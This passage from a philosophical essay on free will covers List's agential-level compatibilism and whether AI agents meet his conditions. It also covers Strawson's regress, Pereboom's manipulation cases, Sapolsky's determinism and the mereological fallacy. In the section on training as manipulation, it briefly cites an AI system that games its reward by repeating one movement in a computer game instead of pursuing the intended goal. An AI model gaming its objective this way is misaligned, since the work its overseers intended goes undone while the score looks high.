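- **Causal control.** Its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. List follows judges, who draw this distinction without asking whether the adult could have broken a law of nature or had made her own character. His account therefore has no equivalent of Kane's ultimate responsibility. He also separates free will from moral responsibility, which in his view requires a capacity for moral thought as well. On this account, great apes may well have free will but little moral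 responsibility.

List's argument that people meet the conditions comes from the social sciences. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for several, that she compared them in light of her preferences, and that she chose one on that basis. Economists explain shopping in the same way. Without these assumptions, List says, we would have to explain people's behaviour the way we explain the drifting of air molecules. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), he combines this with the general principle that our best guide to what exists in any domain is our best science of that domain. In *1. The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, on The Brains Blog, he compares the sceptic about free will to someone who concludes that unemployment doesn't exist because quantum mechanics doesn't mention it.

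Still, scientists can find an assumption useful without being committed to its truth. Economists often assume that consumers are perfectly rational, and few of them believe it. List needs the stronger claim that explanations of human behaviour would fail without real options. He points out that adding or removing an option can change what people are likely to choose, even when they would never have chosen that option. This shows that options belong in the explanation. But a compatibilist could interpret them as describing what *would* happen if Anna chose each one, which is a weaker claim than that each choice is open to her.

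### Frankfurt, Luther and the ability to do otherwise

Many compatibilists would drop the condition of alternative possibilities, mainly because of Frankfurt's argument against the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. In the example of Anna and Black, Black's presence rules out the film but plays no part in why Anna chooses the book. Frankfurt argued that something that plays no part in why a person acted cannot excuse her. So Anna is responsible for her choice, although she could not have chosen otherwise.

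Dennett made a similar point using a real person, Martin Luther. When the Church told Luther to reaffirm or renounce his criticisms, he reaffirmed them and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett observed that Luther was taking full responsibility for what he did, and that we don't hear his words as an excuse.

List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values, which he was not prepared to do. On this reading, Luther's remark describes how firmly he made his choice. The reading is natural, but it leaves a harder case, in which Luther's conscience makes recanting psychologically impossible. Kane could still call Luther free in that case, because Luther had formed his conscience through earlier choices. None of List's three conditions concerns the past, so List would have to say that Luther lacked free will at that moment, even if he had it at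 other times.

List suggests describing the agent's state in Frankfurt's case separately from the state of her surroundings. Given Anna's own state, the film is still an option, and only Black's presence rules it out. This resembles Vihvelin's reply that Anna keeps her ability because Black never removes it. List's suggestion works if free will depends on the agent's own condition rather than on what she could have brought about with Black in the room.

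More generally, List keeps the condition because free will without alternatives seems "watered down". Most people think of a free choice as a fork in the road. He also rejects the usual compatibilist ways of weakening the requirement. The conditional reading of "could" fails in cases like Luke's agoraphobia. Another reading takes "Anna could have watched the film" to mean that she has a general disposition to do such things. That gives the wrong answer about a pianist who plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly at home but freezes in an audition, because she has the disposition but can't play the sonata at the audition. List therefore wants the film to be an outright possibility for Anna, even in a deterministic world. *No easy compatibilism* explains that compatibilists who defend the ability to do otherwise have usually denied that the past or the laws are fixed, which is more than many philosophers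 can accept. List tries to defend that ability without denying either.

### Determined in detail, open in outline

List's strategy depends on what we hold fixed when we say that someone "can" do something. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which speakers often leave unstated. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. Kratzer imagined a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a professor who replies that of course he couldn't, given the whole situation of the crime, including all the murderer's dispositions. The professor has misunderstood the judge, who wanted to know what the man could have done in view of only some aspects of the situation. List proposes that the relevant aspects are the ones that appear in our best theory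 of human agency.

For example, suppose a system has four fine-grained states, and its laws allow only two transitions, from state 1 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4. These could be complete physical states of Anna and her living room. A psychologist would describe them more coarsely. States 1 and 2 differ in the activity of a few neurons, but in both Anna is torn between the book and the film.

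| | Physical description | Psychological description |
|---|---|---|
| One possible history | 1, then 3 | Torn, then reading |
| The other possible history | 2, then 4 | Torn, then watching the film |

List defines determinism as the claim that any two possible histories that match up to some time also match from then on. The physical histories satisfy this because they differ from the start. The psychological histories don't, because they match while Anna is torn and then diverge. So the same system is deterministic under the physical description and indeterministic under the psychological one.

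List calls what an agent can do "agentially possible". Anna can watch the film at a certain time if she watches it in at least one possible history that matches her actual history up to that time, *with both histories described at the level of agents*. If she is in state 1, she will read. But watching the film is still agentially possible for her, because a history in which she watches it matches hers in every psychological respect up to that time.

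A coarse description doesn't always create alternatives. If states 1 and 2 both led to states that count as reading, a torn Anna could only read. Physical chance doesn't always create them either. It might take a system from state 5 to either 6 or 7, but if these count as the same psychological state, it gives the agent no alternative. On List's account, indeterminism in physics is neither necessary nor sufficient for the openness that free will needs.

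List agrees with libertarians, however, that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency (*3. The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, The Brains Blog). If our best psychology showed that a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances allow her only one action, his account would imply that she has no free will. He told the journalist John Horgan the same in an interview, *Free Will Is Real*. List considers such a discovery unlikely, because genes, upbringing and social background have so far explained only part of the variation in what people do.

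### Intentions as difference-makers

The condition of causal control has to survive Kim's exclusion argument, which concludes that Anna's brain does all the work and her decision none. List's answer comes from work with the philosopher Peter Menzies, published in 2009. On their account, Anna's intention to pick up the book is the difference-making cause of her doing so if two counterfactuals are true:

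1. If she did not have the intention, she would not pick up the book.
2. If she had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also pick up the book.

Both seem true. The exact pattern of firing neurons that made up her intention fails the first test because a slightly different pattern would have had the same effect, as Potter and Mitchell also argue. So the exact pattern was enough to produce the movement but did not make the difference to it. List and Menzies reject Kim's conclusion because, in their sense of "cause", something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it.

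Stating the test as a pair of counterfactuals makes it clearer that its result depends on the facts. If a tiny change in Anna's neurons would have sent her hand to the remote control while her intention stayed the same, her intention would not have been the difference-maker. A defender of Kim may still object that List and Menzies have identified only the most useful thing to mention when explaining the movement, and that the neurons move the hand. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether causation is more than a dependable pattern of difference-making, which philosophers also dispute outside the debate on free will.

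Alternative possibilities and causal control are also in some tension. In the four-state example, being torn does not make the difference to whether Anna reads, since the same mental state leads to the film if she is in state 2. List can deal with this by separating two moments. While she is torn, both actions are open, and once she has formed an intention, that intention controls her hand. But which intention she forms depends on whether she was in state 1 or state 2, and nothing in her psychology corresponds to that difference. This looks very similar to the luck problem that van Inwagen raised for libertarians.

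According to the Brains Blog, List replies that openness is not the same as randomness. A theory of agency distinguishes what someone could choose from what she will choose, and her reasons usually explain the latter. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink, so his friends can predict his order, but he could still order wine. This account is convincing when a person's reasons favour one option, as Luther's and List's do, but less helpful when they don't, as with Anna and Kane's businesswoman.

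### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

List thinks many existing AI systems plausibly meet the condition of intentional agency, though he doesn't set out to prove that any of them has free will. One objection is that a language model has nothing stable enough to count as a belief, because it answers differently when a question is reworded and learned only to produce likely text. List replies with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, keeping track of what is true could be a very good way to predict it, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units inside language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened. This is evidence that the models contain something like a map, but showing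 that they have beliefs would also require evidence that they use the map to decide what to do.

List thinks that when we explain a system as an agent, we already credit it with alternatives. If we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we want to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping, and an answer in terms of the car's goals and information treats both as options. To test for causal control, we would ask whether the system's actions vary reliably with its goals and representations. Suppose someone tells Anna's AI agent that the cinema has closed, and the agent looks for another one. If it would do so however the message was worded and whatever computer it was running on, then "it believes the cinema is closed" identifies what made the difference better than any list of the chip's operations.

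An AI system's free will would belong to the whole system that makes choices, not to the computer, just as free will belongs to a person and not to her brain. Under integrated information theory (IIT), by contrast, whether a machine has free will depends on its hardware.

According to List, we should attribute free will to a system only when treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour *clearly better* than not doing so. This excludes thermostats and chess computers, even though we can describe both as making choices. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, "believes" that it is colder, and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but we can explain it completely as a switch that responds to temperature. A chess computer considers every legal move and picks the one that scores highest, but we can also describe it as a rule that assigns one next position to each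 position on the board, with no mention of options or goals.

The chess computer is a harder case than the thermostat. Nobody could write out its rule position by position, because there are far too many positions. We would instead state the rule as "make the move that maximises the score", and List concedes in a footnote that someone might say this still uses the language of choice. A language model can also be described as a fixed mathematical rule, one that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. If having such a rule disqualifies the chess computer from free will, it should disqualify the language model too. List therefore has to rely on the claim that the rule explains chess moves tolerably well but explains an AI agent's behaviour badly. That difference is a matter of degree, and he allows that judgements of free will can come in degrees.

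### Martela's case that some AI agents already qualify

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, went further in 2025. Following Dennett and List, he defends what he calls functional free will. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he holds that if we observe something from the outside and have to assume it makes free choices to understand its behaviour, then it has free will. He adds that we can't observe anyone from the inside anyway.

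Martela applies this to two examples described in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* Voyager is an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Such agents can set themselves goals, break these into steps and change tactics when something goes wrong. Spitenik is a fictional assassin drone with roughly the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain either one's behaviour is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He thinks the conclusion applies broadly to agents built on language models.

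Spitenik is weak evidence because Martela invented it and could give it whatever behaviour his argument needed. The example mainly shows what List's conditions would imply about a machine of that kind. Voyager is a real program, but Martela's claim that treating it as an agent is the "only viable" way to explain its behaviour seems too strong. Someone who knows how the program works can explain from the design stance that it keeps taking on new tasks because its makers built it to ask a language model what to do next. But to explain why it is digging for iron at a given moment, they would probably have to mention what it is trying to make. Martela's claim may therefore hold for Voyager's particular moves but not for all of its behaviour.

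Martela distinguishes functional free will from *physical* free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of causes, and he does not claim that AI agents have the physical kind. List dislikes this distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, in people as much as in machines, so an intention can be in control without altering the physics. List's position is more consistent. If Martela thinks that people also lack physical free will, the distinction doesn't separate them from AI agents. If he thinks that people have it, he needs a separate argument, because his functional test can't show that they do.

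### Acting without a prompt

Many AI systems do nothing until someone instructs them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should therefore see their agency as part of a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do. List answers that a system can have free will while it is choosing and be on standby the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for a long period and deals flexibly with threats nobody had defined in advance.

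AI agents have since moved closer to List's drone. In 2026 an agent can work for hours on a single instruction, choosing tools, noticing that an attempt has failed and trying something else. Saying that such a system merely reacts to a prompt now explains little of what it does. But long unsupervised work does not by itself show initiative, since an agent could make thousands of small choices over a whole day and pursue only the goal it was given. List thinks that initiative lies on a continuum and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. Someone who shares Kane's concern about the origin of goals will object that what matters is where those objectives came from.

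### Is the openness only ignorance?

The most common objection to List's account is that Anna's alternatives exist only in an incomplete description of her. Jesús Zamora, commenting on The Brains Blog, compares her to the weather. A record of the temperature, air pressure and wind over every square metre of the Earth's surface might not be enough to determine whether it will rain tomorrow in a particular place. We would conclude that the record leaves something out, not that the atmosphere has several real futures. In a deterministic world, two exact physical copies of Anna would do the same thing.

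List makes three replies. First, scientists are realists about higher-level things such as organisms and economies when their explanations require them, so they should take higher-level indeterminism equally seriously. Second, saying that the physical state fixes what Anna does only repeats that physics is deterministic, which he has already granted. His definition of openness at the level of agents doesn't mention physical states, and in his view it shouldn't. Third, there may be no fundamental level at all. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of ever finer descriptions, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent, and in such a world it would make no sense to ask whether things are *really* determined.

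These replies show that higher-level indeterminism is a genuine property of some systems, but not that it is the property that matters for freedom. Suppose God runs van Inwagen's replays in a deterministic world. If he restores everything exactly, Alice tells the truth in all 1,001 runs. She lies in some runs only if he restores her psychological state but lets the physical details vary. List would say that the second kind of replay tests what Alice can do. An incompatibilist will reply that those physical details determined what she did, and that she had no control over them.

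The consequence argument can be adapted in the same way. Anna has no choice about being in state 1 rather than state 2, or about the fact that state 1 leads to reading, so by van Inwagen's rule Beta she has no choice about reading. List can say that this argument uses a physical sense of "no choice" that is irrelevant to agents, just as the professor's sense of "could" was irrelevant to the judge. But courts listen to evidence about a defendant's brain if it bears on what he was able to do. List would presumably answer that a tumour matters only because it damages capacities that psychology recognises. He would then have to explain why a physical difference that fixes someone's action without damaging any capacity should never matter.

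Several critics argue that an account of what agents can do can't leave out the physical details. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an example called the atomic slit case to argue that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions List is committed to, and in this model physical determinism does imply that agents cannot do otherwise. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List's possibilities are still hypothetical, as they are for ordinary compatibilists. Peck's objection has some merit, because the film is possible for Anna in the sense that she would have watched it if her neurons had been slightly different, and that is hard to distinguish from the conditional reading of "could" that List rejected as too easily satisfied.

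### Who is doing the explaining?

List attributes free will to a system when we have good reason to explain it as a choosing agent, but how good an explanation is seems to depend on who needs it. A player may only be able to make sense of a chess program as an opponent that wants to win, while its programmer can explain its moves by a scoring rule and a search. If researchers learn to trace every output of a language model to understandable steps in its program, they may no longer need to talk about its beliefs. But it would be odd if the model lost its free will because they understood it better.

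List's change to Dennett is meant to prevent this. If explanatory success is only evidence of agency, better tools might show that the model had never been an agent, but they couldn't change whether it is one. However, List also says we could attribute free will to an AI system so complex that other kinds of explanation are "practically infeasible". This weakens his realism, because what is feasible depends on the people doing the explaining. He gives a better argument in the interview with Horgan, where he says that even if we could describe human behaviour molecule by molecule, we would miss the beliefs and preferences that most naturally explain it. Many different arrangements of Anna's neurons would have sent her hand to the same book. An observer who could compute every movement of her neurons would still have missed this fact, which doesn't depend on anyone's limitations.

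But the argument doesn't distinguish people from simpler machines. A thousand different chess programs, each on a different kind of chip, would all recapture a queen, and someone who tracked only the electrical currents would miss what the programs have in common. So List can avoid making free will depend on who is explaining the behaviour, but he will then find it harder to deny that a chess computer has free will.

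### Goals of one's own

Gholami and Hosseini (2026), in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, accept List's conditions as necessary for free will but deny that they are sufficient. They think he has described functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without a human in control at each moment. They place it on the lowest of three levels:

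| Level | What it requires | Which AI systems have it now |
|---|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Flexible pursuit of goals | Self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks |
| Strong free will | The ability to revise ultimate goals in the light of values, which they say needs phenomenal consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret | None |
| Moral responsibility | Sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons | None |

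They also worry that developers will escape blame by saying that the system decided. List's account does little to support that excuse, because he separates free will from responsibility. A system could meet all his conditions for free will and still not be an appropriate target for blame.

According to The Brains Blog, List calls free will an emergent phenomenon that does not reduce to physical processes. He also uses his account of difference-making to try to show that intentions are real causes. Gholami and Hosseini therefore seem mistaken when they criticise him for rejecting emergence, and so treating higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries of what the parts do.

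Their point about the origin of goals, which they take from Kane, is more serious. Neither AI agents nor people choose their first goals, but people can come to reject what they grew up wanting, as someone might leave a family business or a religion. None of List's conditions requires this ability, which seems to be part of what many people value in free will.

Exactly what the ability involves is hard to say. Someone who gives up a goal for a reason must be judging it by something else she cares about, so the goal was not quite ultimate. If she gives it up for no reason, the change looks arbitrary. Perhaps the most we can ask is that an agent be able to question any one of its goals in light of the others. A machine could conceivably do that by detecting that two of its goals conflict and permanently dropping the one that fits worst with the rest.

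Gholami and Hosseini would deny that this was revision based on *values*, because they think caring about a value requires feeling, so a machine that feels nothing doesn't care which aim it drops. List thinks consciousness and free will are separate in principle. A being that behaved exactly like Anna but had no experiences could meet his three conditions, while one that passively underwent experiences might meet none of them. His real-world example is companies, which he thinks can have goals, options and control over what they do, although he doesn't suppose they are conscious. A company can also abandon the purpose its founders gave it. But its members' feelings may be what makes the change a matter of values, so the example doesn't show that a machine with no feelings anywhere in it could do the same.

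## Arguments that neither brains nor programs contain free will

Gholami and Hosseini argue that machines lack free will because no machine can rethink its ultimate goals as a person can. Galen Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but denies that this could make them ultimately responsible for what they do. He, Pereboom and Sapolsky think nobody will find free will in a brain or a program because it doesn't exist. Other critics, of whom Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker are the best known, object to the search because they think people plainly do choose, and that it is a mistake to look for the chooser among a person's parts.

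### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, asks us to imagine going to buy a cake with our last ten-pound note. On the steps of the shop, someone is collecting money for Oxfam, a charity. It seems completely up to us what happens next. Suppose Anna is in this situation and gives the money away. Strawson's Basic Argument then goes like this:

1. Anna gives the money because of the way she is, mentally speaking. She cares more about famine than about cake.
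2. So to be ultimately responsible for giving it, she must be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could make such a choice only in the light of values and preferences she already had.
5. So she must also be responsible for those earlier values, which means she must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
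6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
7. So Anna is not ultimately responsible for giving the money, and nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Strawson also states the argument less formally. Heredity and early experience made Anna what she was as a child, and she was not responsible for either. She may later have worked hard to become more generous, but her wish to change and her ability to keep at it came from what she already was.

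Strawson uses "ultimate" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that some people justly suffer for ever in hell. Understanding this doesn't require believing in hell, and he points out that many atheists have believed in this kind of responsibility. *The Bounds of Freedom* defines it more plainly as the kind that could make punishment fair even without any practical justification. This is close to what Pereboom calls basic desert. Strawson thinks the notion is incoherent but not meaningless, like the notion of a round square. We can see that there are no round squares only because we know what one would have to be.

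The argument does not assume determinism. Chance may have influenced Anna's character or her choice, but she is not responsible for chance events either. Kane accepts something like step 2, and Strawson raises the luck objection against Kane's self-forming actions. Strawson also considers the view that the self stands apart from its character and decides between the motives that character provides. He replies that either the self decides as it does because of the way it is itself, in which case the regress starts again, or its decision is partly random. An agent-causal libertarian will say a third possibility is that the agent simply decides. Strawson's argument doesn't refute this, though agent causation has its own difficulty with luck.

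Compatibilists reject step 2. They hold that a responsible person is just a normal, self-aware adult acting without compulsion, and that responsibility need not be "ultimate". Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this sense, but he thinks people believe in a stronger kind of responsibility. He writes that "we may have reached the end of argument" with an imagined critic who insists that ordinary responsibility is enough to make punishment just without qualification.

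Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* challenges Strawson's account of what people believe. Constitutive luck is luck in being the kind of person one is. Hartman argues that our commonsense ideas partly support the demand for self-creation and partly contradict it. For example, we pity the young man on trial in Kane's example when we hear about his childhood, yet we often blame cruel people without wondering whether they chose to be cruel. If Hartman is right, Strawson can't treat step 2 as obvious. But mixed intuitions don't show that step 2 is false, and the argument remains strong against anyone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good.

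Strawson's argument applies to machines as well as people. An AI agent that could rewrite its own goals would have to use its existing goals to decide what to write, so it would be no more ultimately responsible than Anna. On this argument, having a deterministic program doesn't make a machine any less ultimately responsible than a person. In the conference proceedings of AISB, a society for AI research, Samuel Michaelides considers the related possibility that neither determinism nor indeterminism is relevant to free will, and what this would mean for advanced AI.

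### Professor Plum

There is still an obvious difference between Anna and an AI system, which is that other people deliberately made the system the way it is. Pereboom's four-case argument concerns whether that matters. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets it out from his 2014 book. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill White for personal advantage, and succeeds. He reasons selfishly, as he often but not always does. He wants to have the desire he acts on, and he could have resisted it in the sense that he would have refrained if he had expected the consequences for himself to be bad enough. He can also understand moral reasons and sometimes acts on them. He therefore meets the main conditions for responsibility that compatibilists have proposed. Only the origin of his reasoning varies:

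1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so without their intervention.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, intending that in his present circumstances he would decide to kill White.
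3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, before he was old enough to prevent it or change the result.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, whose past and laws of nature together ensure that he reasons selfishly and kills White.

Pereboom thinks we will agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. The programming in Case 2 happens decades earlier, but he doesn't see why a delay should make Plum responsible. Cases 3 and 4 seem to introduce no difference that matters. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible is that causes beyond his control determine his decision in all four cases.

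Someone intended Plum to kill White in the first two cases but not in the fourth. To argue that this difference does not affect Plum's responsibility, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence spontaneously, without a designer, and does what they did. Plum still seems not to be responsible, so the neuroscientists' intentions were apparently not what excused him.

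Compatibilists have two kinds of reply. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes the "soft-line" reply, that Plum is responsible in some of the cases but not in others, because in those others he fails to meet a plausible compatibilist condition. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, takes this line about direct manipulation, arguing that when someone else's activity becomes part of the causal process leading to a person's action, the process is no longer an exercise of that person's own agency. This seems right about Case 1, in which the neuroscientists interfere just as Plum begins to deliberate. The argument is harder to apply to Case 2, where they have been absent for most of his life and he has done all his own thinking during that time.

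Michael McKenna defends a "hard-line" reply. He begins with Case 4 and says it is not clear that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same is true of Plum in Case 1. Pereboom replies that we should begin with an open mind about Case 4 and let the manipulation cases inform our judgment. This is reasonable, but an open-minded reader might also learn from Case 4. Someone who is confident that ordinary people can deserve blame, whatever physics discovers, may decide that her first reaction to Case 1 was wrong. The argument shows that compatibilists have to accept a surprising verdict about Plum or find a relevant difference between the cases, but it doesn't rule out either option.

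### Is training a kind of manipulation?

An AI system resembles Plum in Case 2 much more closely than any human does. Its developers shape its dispositions before it does anything for its users, intending to make it behave in certain ways. Some philosophers who write about machine responsibility have drawn this comparison and concluded that a designed machine, like a victim of covert manipulation, can't be to blame for what it does.

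But someone who reaches this conclusion about machines has to explain why it does not apply to people. If a machine is blameless because causes outside its control determined its goals, Pereboom will say that the same is true of everyone in a deterministic world. If it is blameless because someone designed it, he will cite his case of the spontaneously generated machine, which has no designer. A better suggestion is that the excuse depends on how specific the manipulation is. Plum's programmers knew what he would do to White, whereas AI developers usually aim at general dispositions and often fail to predict particular actions. That difference makes the AI system's situation more like a strict upbringing, which weakens the case for excusing the machine on the ground that its developers manipulated it.

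The comparison also assumes that the machine already meets the conditions Plum meets. Ville Kokko, in the AISB proceedings, describes an AI system that gets a high score in a computer game by repeating one movement on the spot instead of trying to reach the end. Such a system pursues its reward but can't weigh it against anything else, whereas a person who is responsive to reasons considers many conflicting interests and doesn't let a momentary impulse override the rest. Kokko adds that holding an AI system responsible makes practical sense only if the system can treat being held responsible as a reason to behave differently. Machines that can't do this are poor candidates for blame whether or not anyone designed them.

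Søvik, a philosopher at the MF Norwegian School of Theology, defends the opposite conclusion on libertarian grounds. He argues that robots could have event-causal libertarian free will, and a degree of moral responsibility, without being conscious. Strawson and Pereboom would reject his view of robots for the same reasons they reject Kane's view of people. Their arguments against moral responsibility apply to people as much as to machines.

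### Sapolsky's *Determined*

In *Determined*, Sapolsky argues from biology by tracing the causes of a behaviour, such as a man pulling a trigger. Neurons in the man's brain fired a moment earlier. What he had just seen and whether he was tired or hungry affected those neurons, and his hormone levels over the previous hours or days affected how sensitive they were. In the months before that, stress may have altered the connections between them. His adolescence, his childhood, his time in the womb and his genes all helped build his brain. His ancestors' culture influenced how his parents raised him, and evolution influenced all of this.

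Sapolsky argues that the sciences together leave no gap in which a free choice could intervene. He doesn't claim that genetics, endocrinology, or any other single science can explain why the man fired, but he thinks each explains part of what the others leave out. He challenges believers in free will to find a neuron, or a whole brain, that produced some behaviour independently of its biological history. Appealing to chaos does not help them, because a chaotic system may be unpredictable and still deterministic. He thinks emergence and quantum indeterminacy don't help either.

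The argument is most persuasive when applied to effort. Many people accept that talent is a matter of luck but think that what someone does with it is up to her. Sapolsky answers that self-control depends largely on the frontal cortex, which is as much a product of genes and experience as the rest of the body. He imagines a student at her graduation and a man collecting the rubbish afterwards. If they had swapped genes, wombs, families and everything else that had ever happened to them, he argues, they would have swapped places too, and neither of them earned the difference between their positions. People once blamed those who had epileptic seizures, sometimes accusing them of witchcraft, and stopped when they understood the disease. Sapolsky thinks we should withhold blame from everyone in the same way. We would keep a car with faulty brakes off the road without thinking that it deserved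 to suffer, and he would treat dangerous people in much the same way.

Ten years earlier, Fost and Coventry (2013) drew a similar conclusion from neuroscience in *Remaking responsibility*. They describe experiments in which a monkey watches a field of moving dots and pushes a joystick in the direction most of them are moving. Stimulating one area of the monkey's parietal lobe can make it push the joystick to the right when the dots are not moving to the right. Fost and Coventry argue that neurons cause other neurons to fire in an unbroken chain, so a conscious intention has nothing to add. They compare intentions to a gust that seems to blow over a beach umbrella but no longer counts as the cause once a physicist explains the fall more fully in terms of volumes of gas.

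But the gust is moving gas, so the physicist has described what knocked the umbrella over in more detail without showing that the gust didn't do it. Fost and Coventry's conclusion relies on an assumption like Kim's, that a physical cause excludes a mental one. The monkey experiments show that choices depend on neurons, which Balaguer and most compatibilists already believe.

### Does Sapolsky set the bar too high?

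Compatibilists such as Dennett and John Martin Fischer, who reviewed *Determined* critically, think free will does not require what Sapolsky asks for, which is a neuron that acts independently of its history. Such a neuron would be useless, because if nothing that had happened to Anna had affected her brain, she couldn't remember what Oxfam was or care about famine. Compatibilists want her history to equip her to recognise good reasons and act on them, so they don't count the fact that she has a history as an objection. Even Kane does not ask for what Sapolsky demands, since the businesswoman's conscience and ambition both come from her past.

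This criticism is correct about the neuron. Sapolsky can reply that he is mainly interested in blame, and that nobody deserves blame for the results of a history she did not choose. This reply is serious, but it is Strawson's argument with biological detail added. Neuroscience can show in great detail that Anna did not make herself, but it can't show that she had to make herself to deserve credit, because that is a claim about what desert requires.

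Other critics question whether the biology supports determinism. Mitchell replied to Sapolsky in a series of blog posts called *Undetermined* (2023), arguing that genes and experiences shape people's dispositions without determining every action. Most of the evidence Sapolsky cites is statistical. For example, a violent childhood makes violence more likely in adults, but many people who had one are not violent. Sapolsky would say that the exceptions had other causes. This may be true, but it extrapolates from partial explanations to a complete one. Even so, incomplete evidence for determinism does not show that people have free will, and if chance accounts for what genes and experiences leave open, the luck objection still applies.

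Sapolsky's evidence is a bigger problem for compatibilists than their reply about the neuron suggests. They say that people are responsible if they can control themselves in response to reasons, and he describes many ways in which stress, poverty and injury damage that ability in people who look normal. A compatibilist who takes this seriously may have to excuse more people than courts now do, though she need not excuse everyone.

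The same test gives much the same result for machines. A language model's output depends on its training data, how training changed its parameters, the text in front of it and perhaps a random number. No component acts independently of all this, and engineers can often inspect this history in a way that no biologist can inspect Anna's. If having such a history rules out free will, both people and machines lack it; otherwise, training alone does not rule it out for machines.

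### "The brain decided"

Fost and Coventry write that brains may be biological machines, "compelling us to act in deterministic ways". This wording is odd if a person's thinking simply *is* the working of her brain, because it implies that the brain compels someone separate from it. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that neuroscience is full of sentences like this, and that they rest on a mistake about language.

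In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Bennett and Hacker describe what they call the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Someone commits it by ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. Anna needs her brain to decide, just as an aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but the decision is Anna's and not her brain's. Bennett and Hacker follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we can say that something sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. We learn to use "decide" of people who hesitate, ask for advice, announce what they will do and sometimes change their minds, and a brain does none of these things. Bennett and Hacker therefore consider "the brain decided" meaningless rather than false, unless it is just an odd way of saying that something happened in Anna's brain when she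 decided.

If these arguments are right, researchers will never find the thing that chooses by looking inside the skull. Their failure to find it would not be evidence against free will, just as taking an engine apart and finding no flight in it would not show that aeroplanes cannot fly.

Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). He had distinguished between explanations of people and explanations of their parts in 1969, so he agreed that confusing the two causes trouble. But he denied that ordinary usage settles which words scientists may apply to parts. Parts of the brain, he argued, do things that are somewhat like deciding or remembering, and researchers make progress by describing them that way. They can divide a clever process into less clever ones, and divide those again, until they reach parts so simple that a machine could replace them. Dennett thought that how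 far such descriptions work was an empirical question. The philosopher John Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker confuse the behaviour that tells us someone is in pain with the pain itself, which could occur in the brain.

Dennett seems to be right about scientific language. Words often acquire new uses in research, and it would be unhelpful to forbid neuroscientists to say that the visual system infers depth from shadows. Bennett and Hacker have a stronger case when such language is used to draw conclusions about responsibility. "Anna's brain decided, so Anna didn't" assumes that only one of them can have decided. But if "Anna's brain decided" means that processes in her brain led her to give the money, it describes how *she* decided.

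The charge of mereological fallacy undermines a careless way of expressing scepticism about free will, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' worry about a person's history. Each step of Strawson's Basic Argument is about a person, what she does, and why she is the way she is, and none mentions her brain. A reader can therefore accept everything Bennett and Hacker say about grammar and still reach Strawson's conclusion. Sapolsky could also restate his case by saying that a *person's* biology and history explain what she does.

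### "The model decided"

People now say "the model decided" much as they say "the brain decided". They commit the same fallacy if the model is only part of a larger agent. When Anna's AI agent buys a cinema ticket, the language model proposes each step, but other software stores the agent's notes, runs its searches and sends the payment. The model can't buy anything on its own, so it is more accurate to say that the agent bought the ticket, just as Anna, not her brain, gave the money to Oxfam. List similarly attributes a machine's free will to the whole system that chooses.

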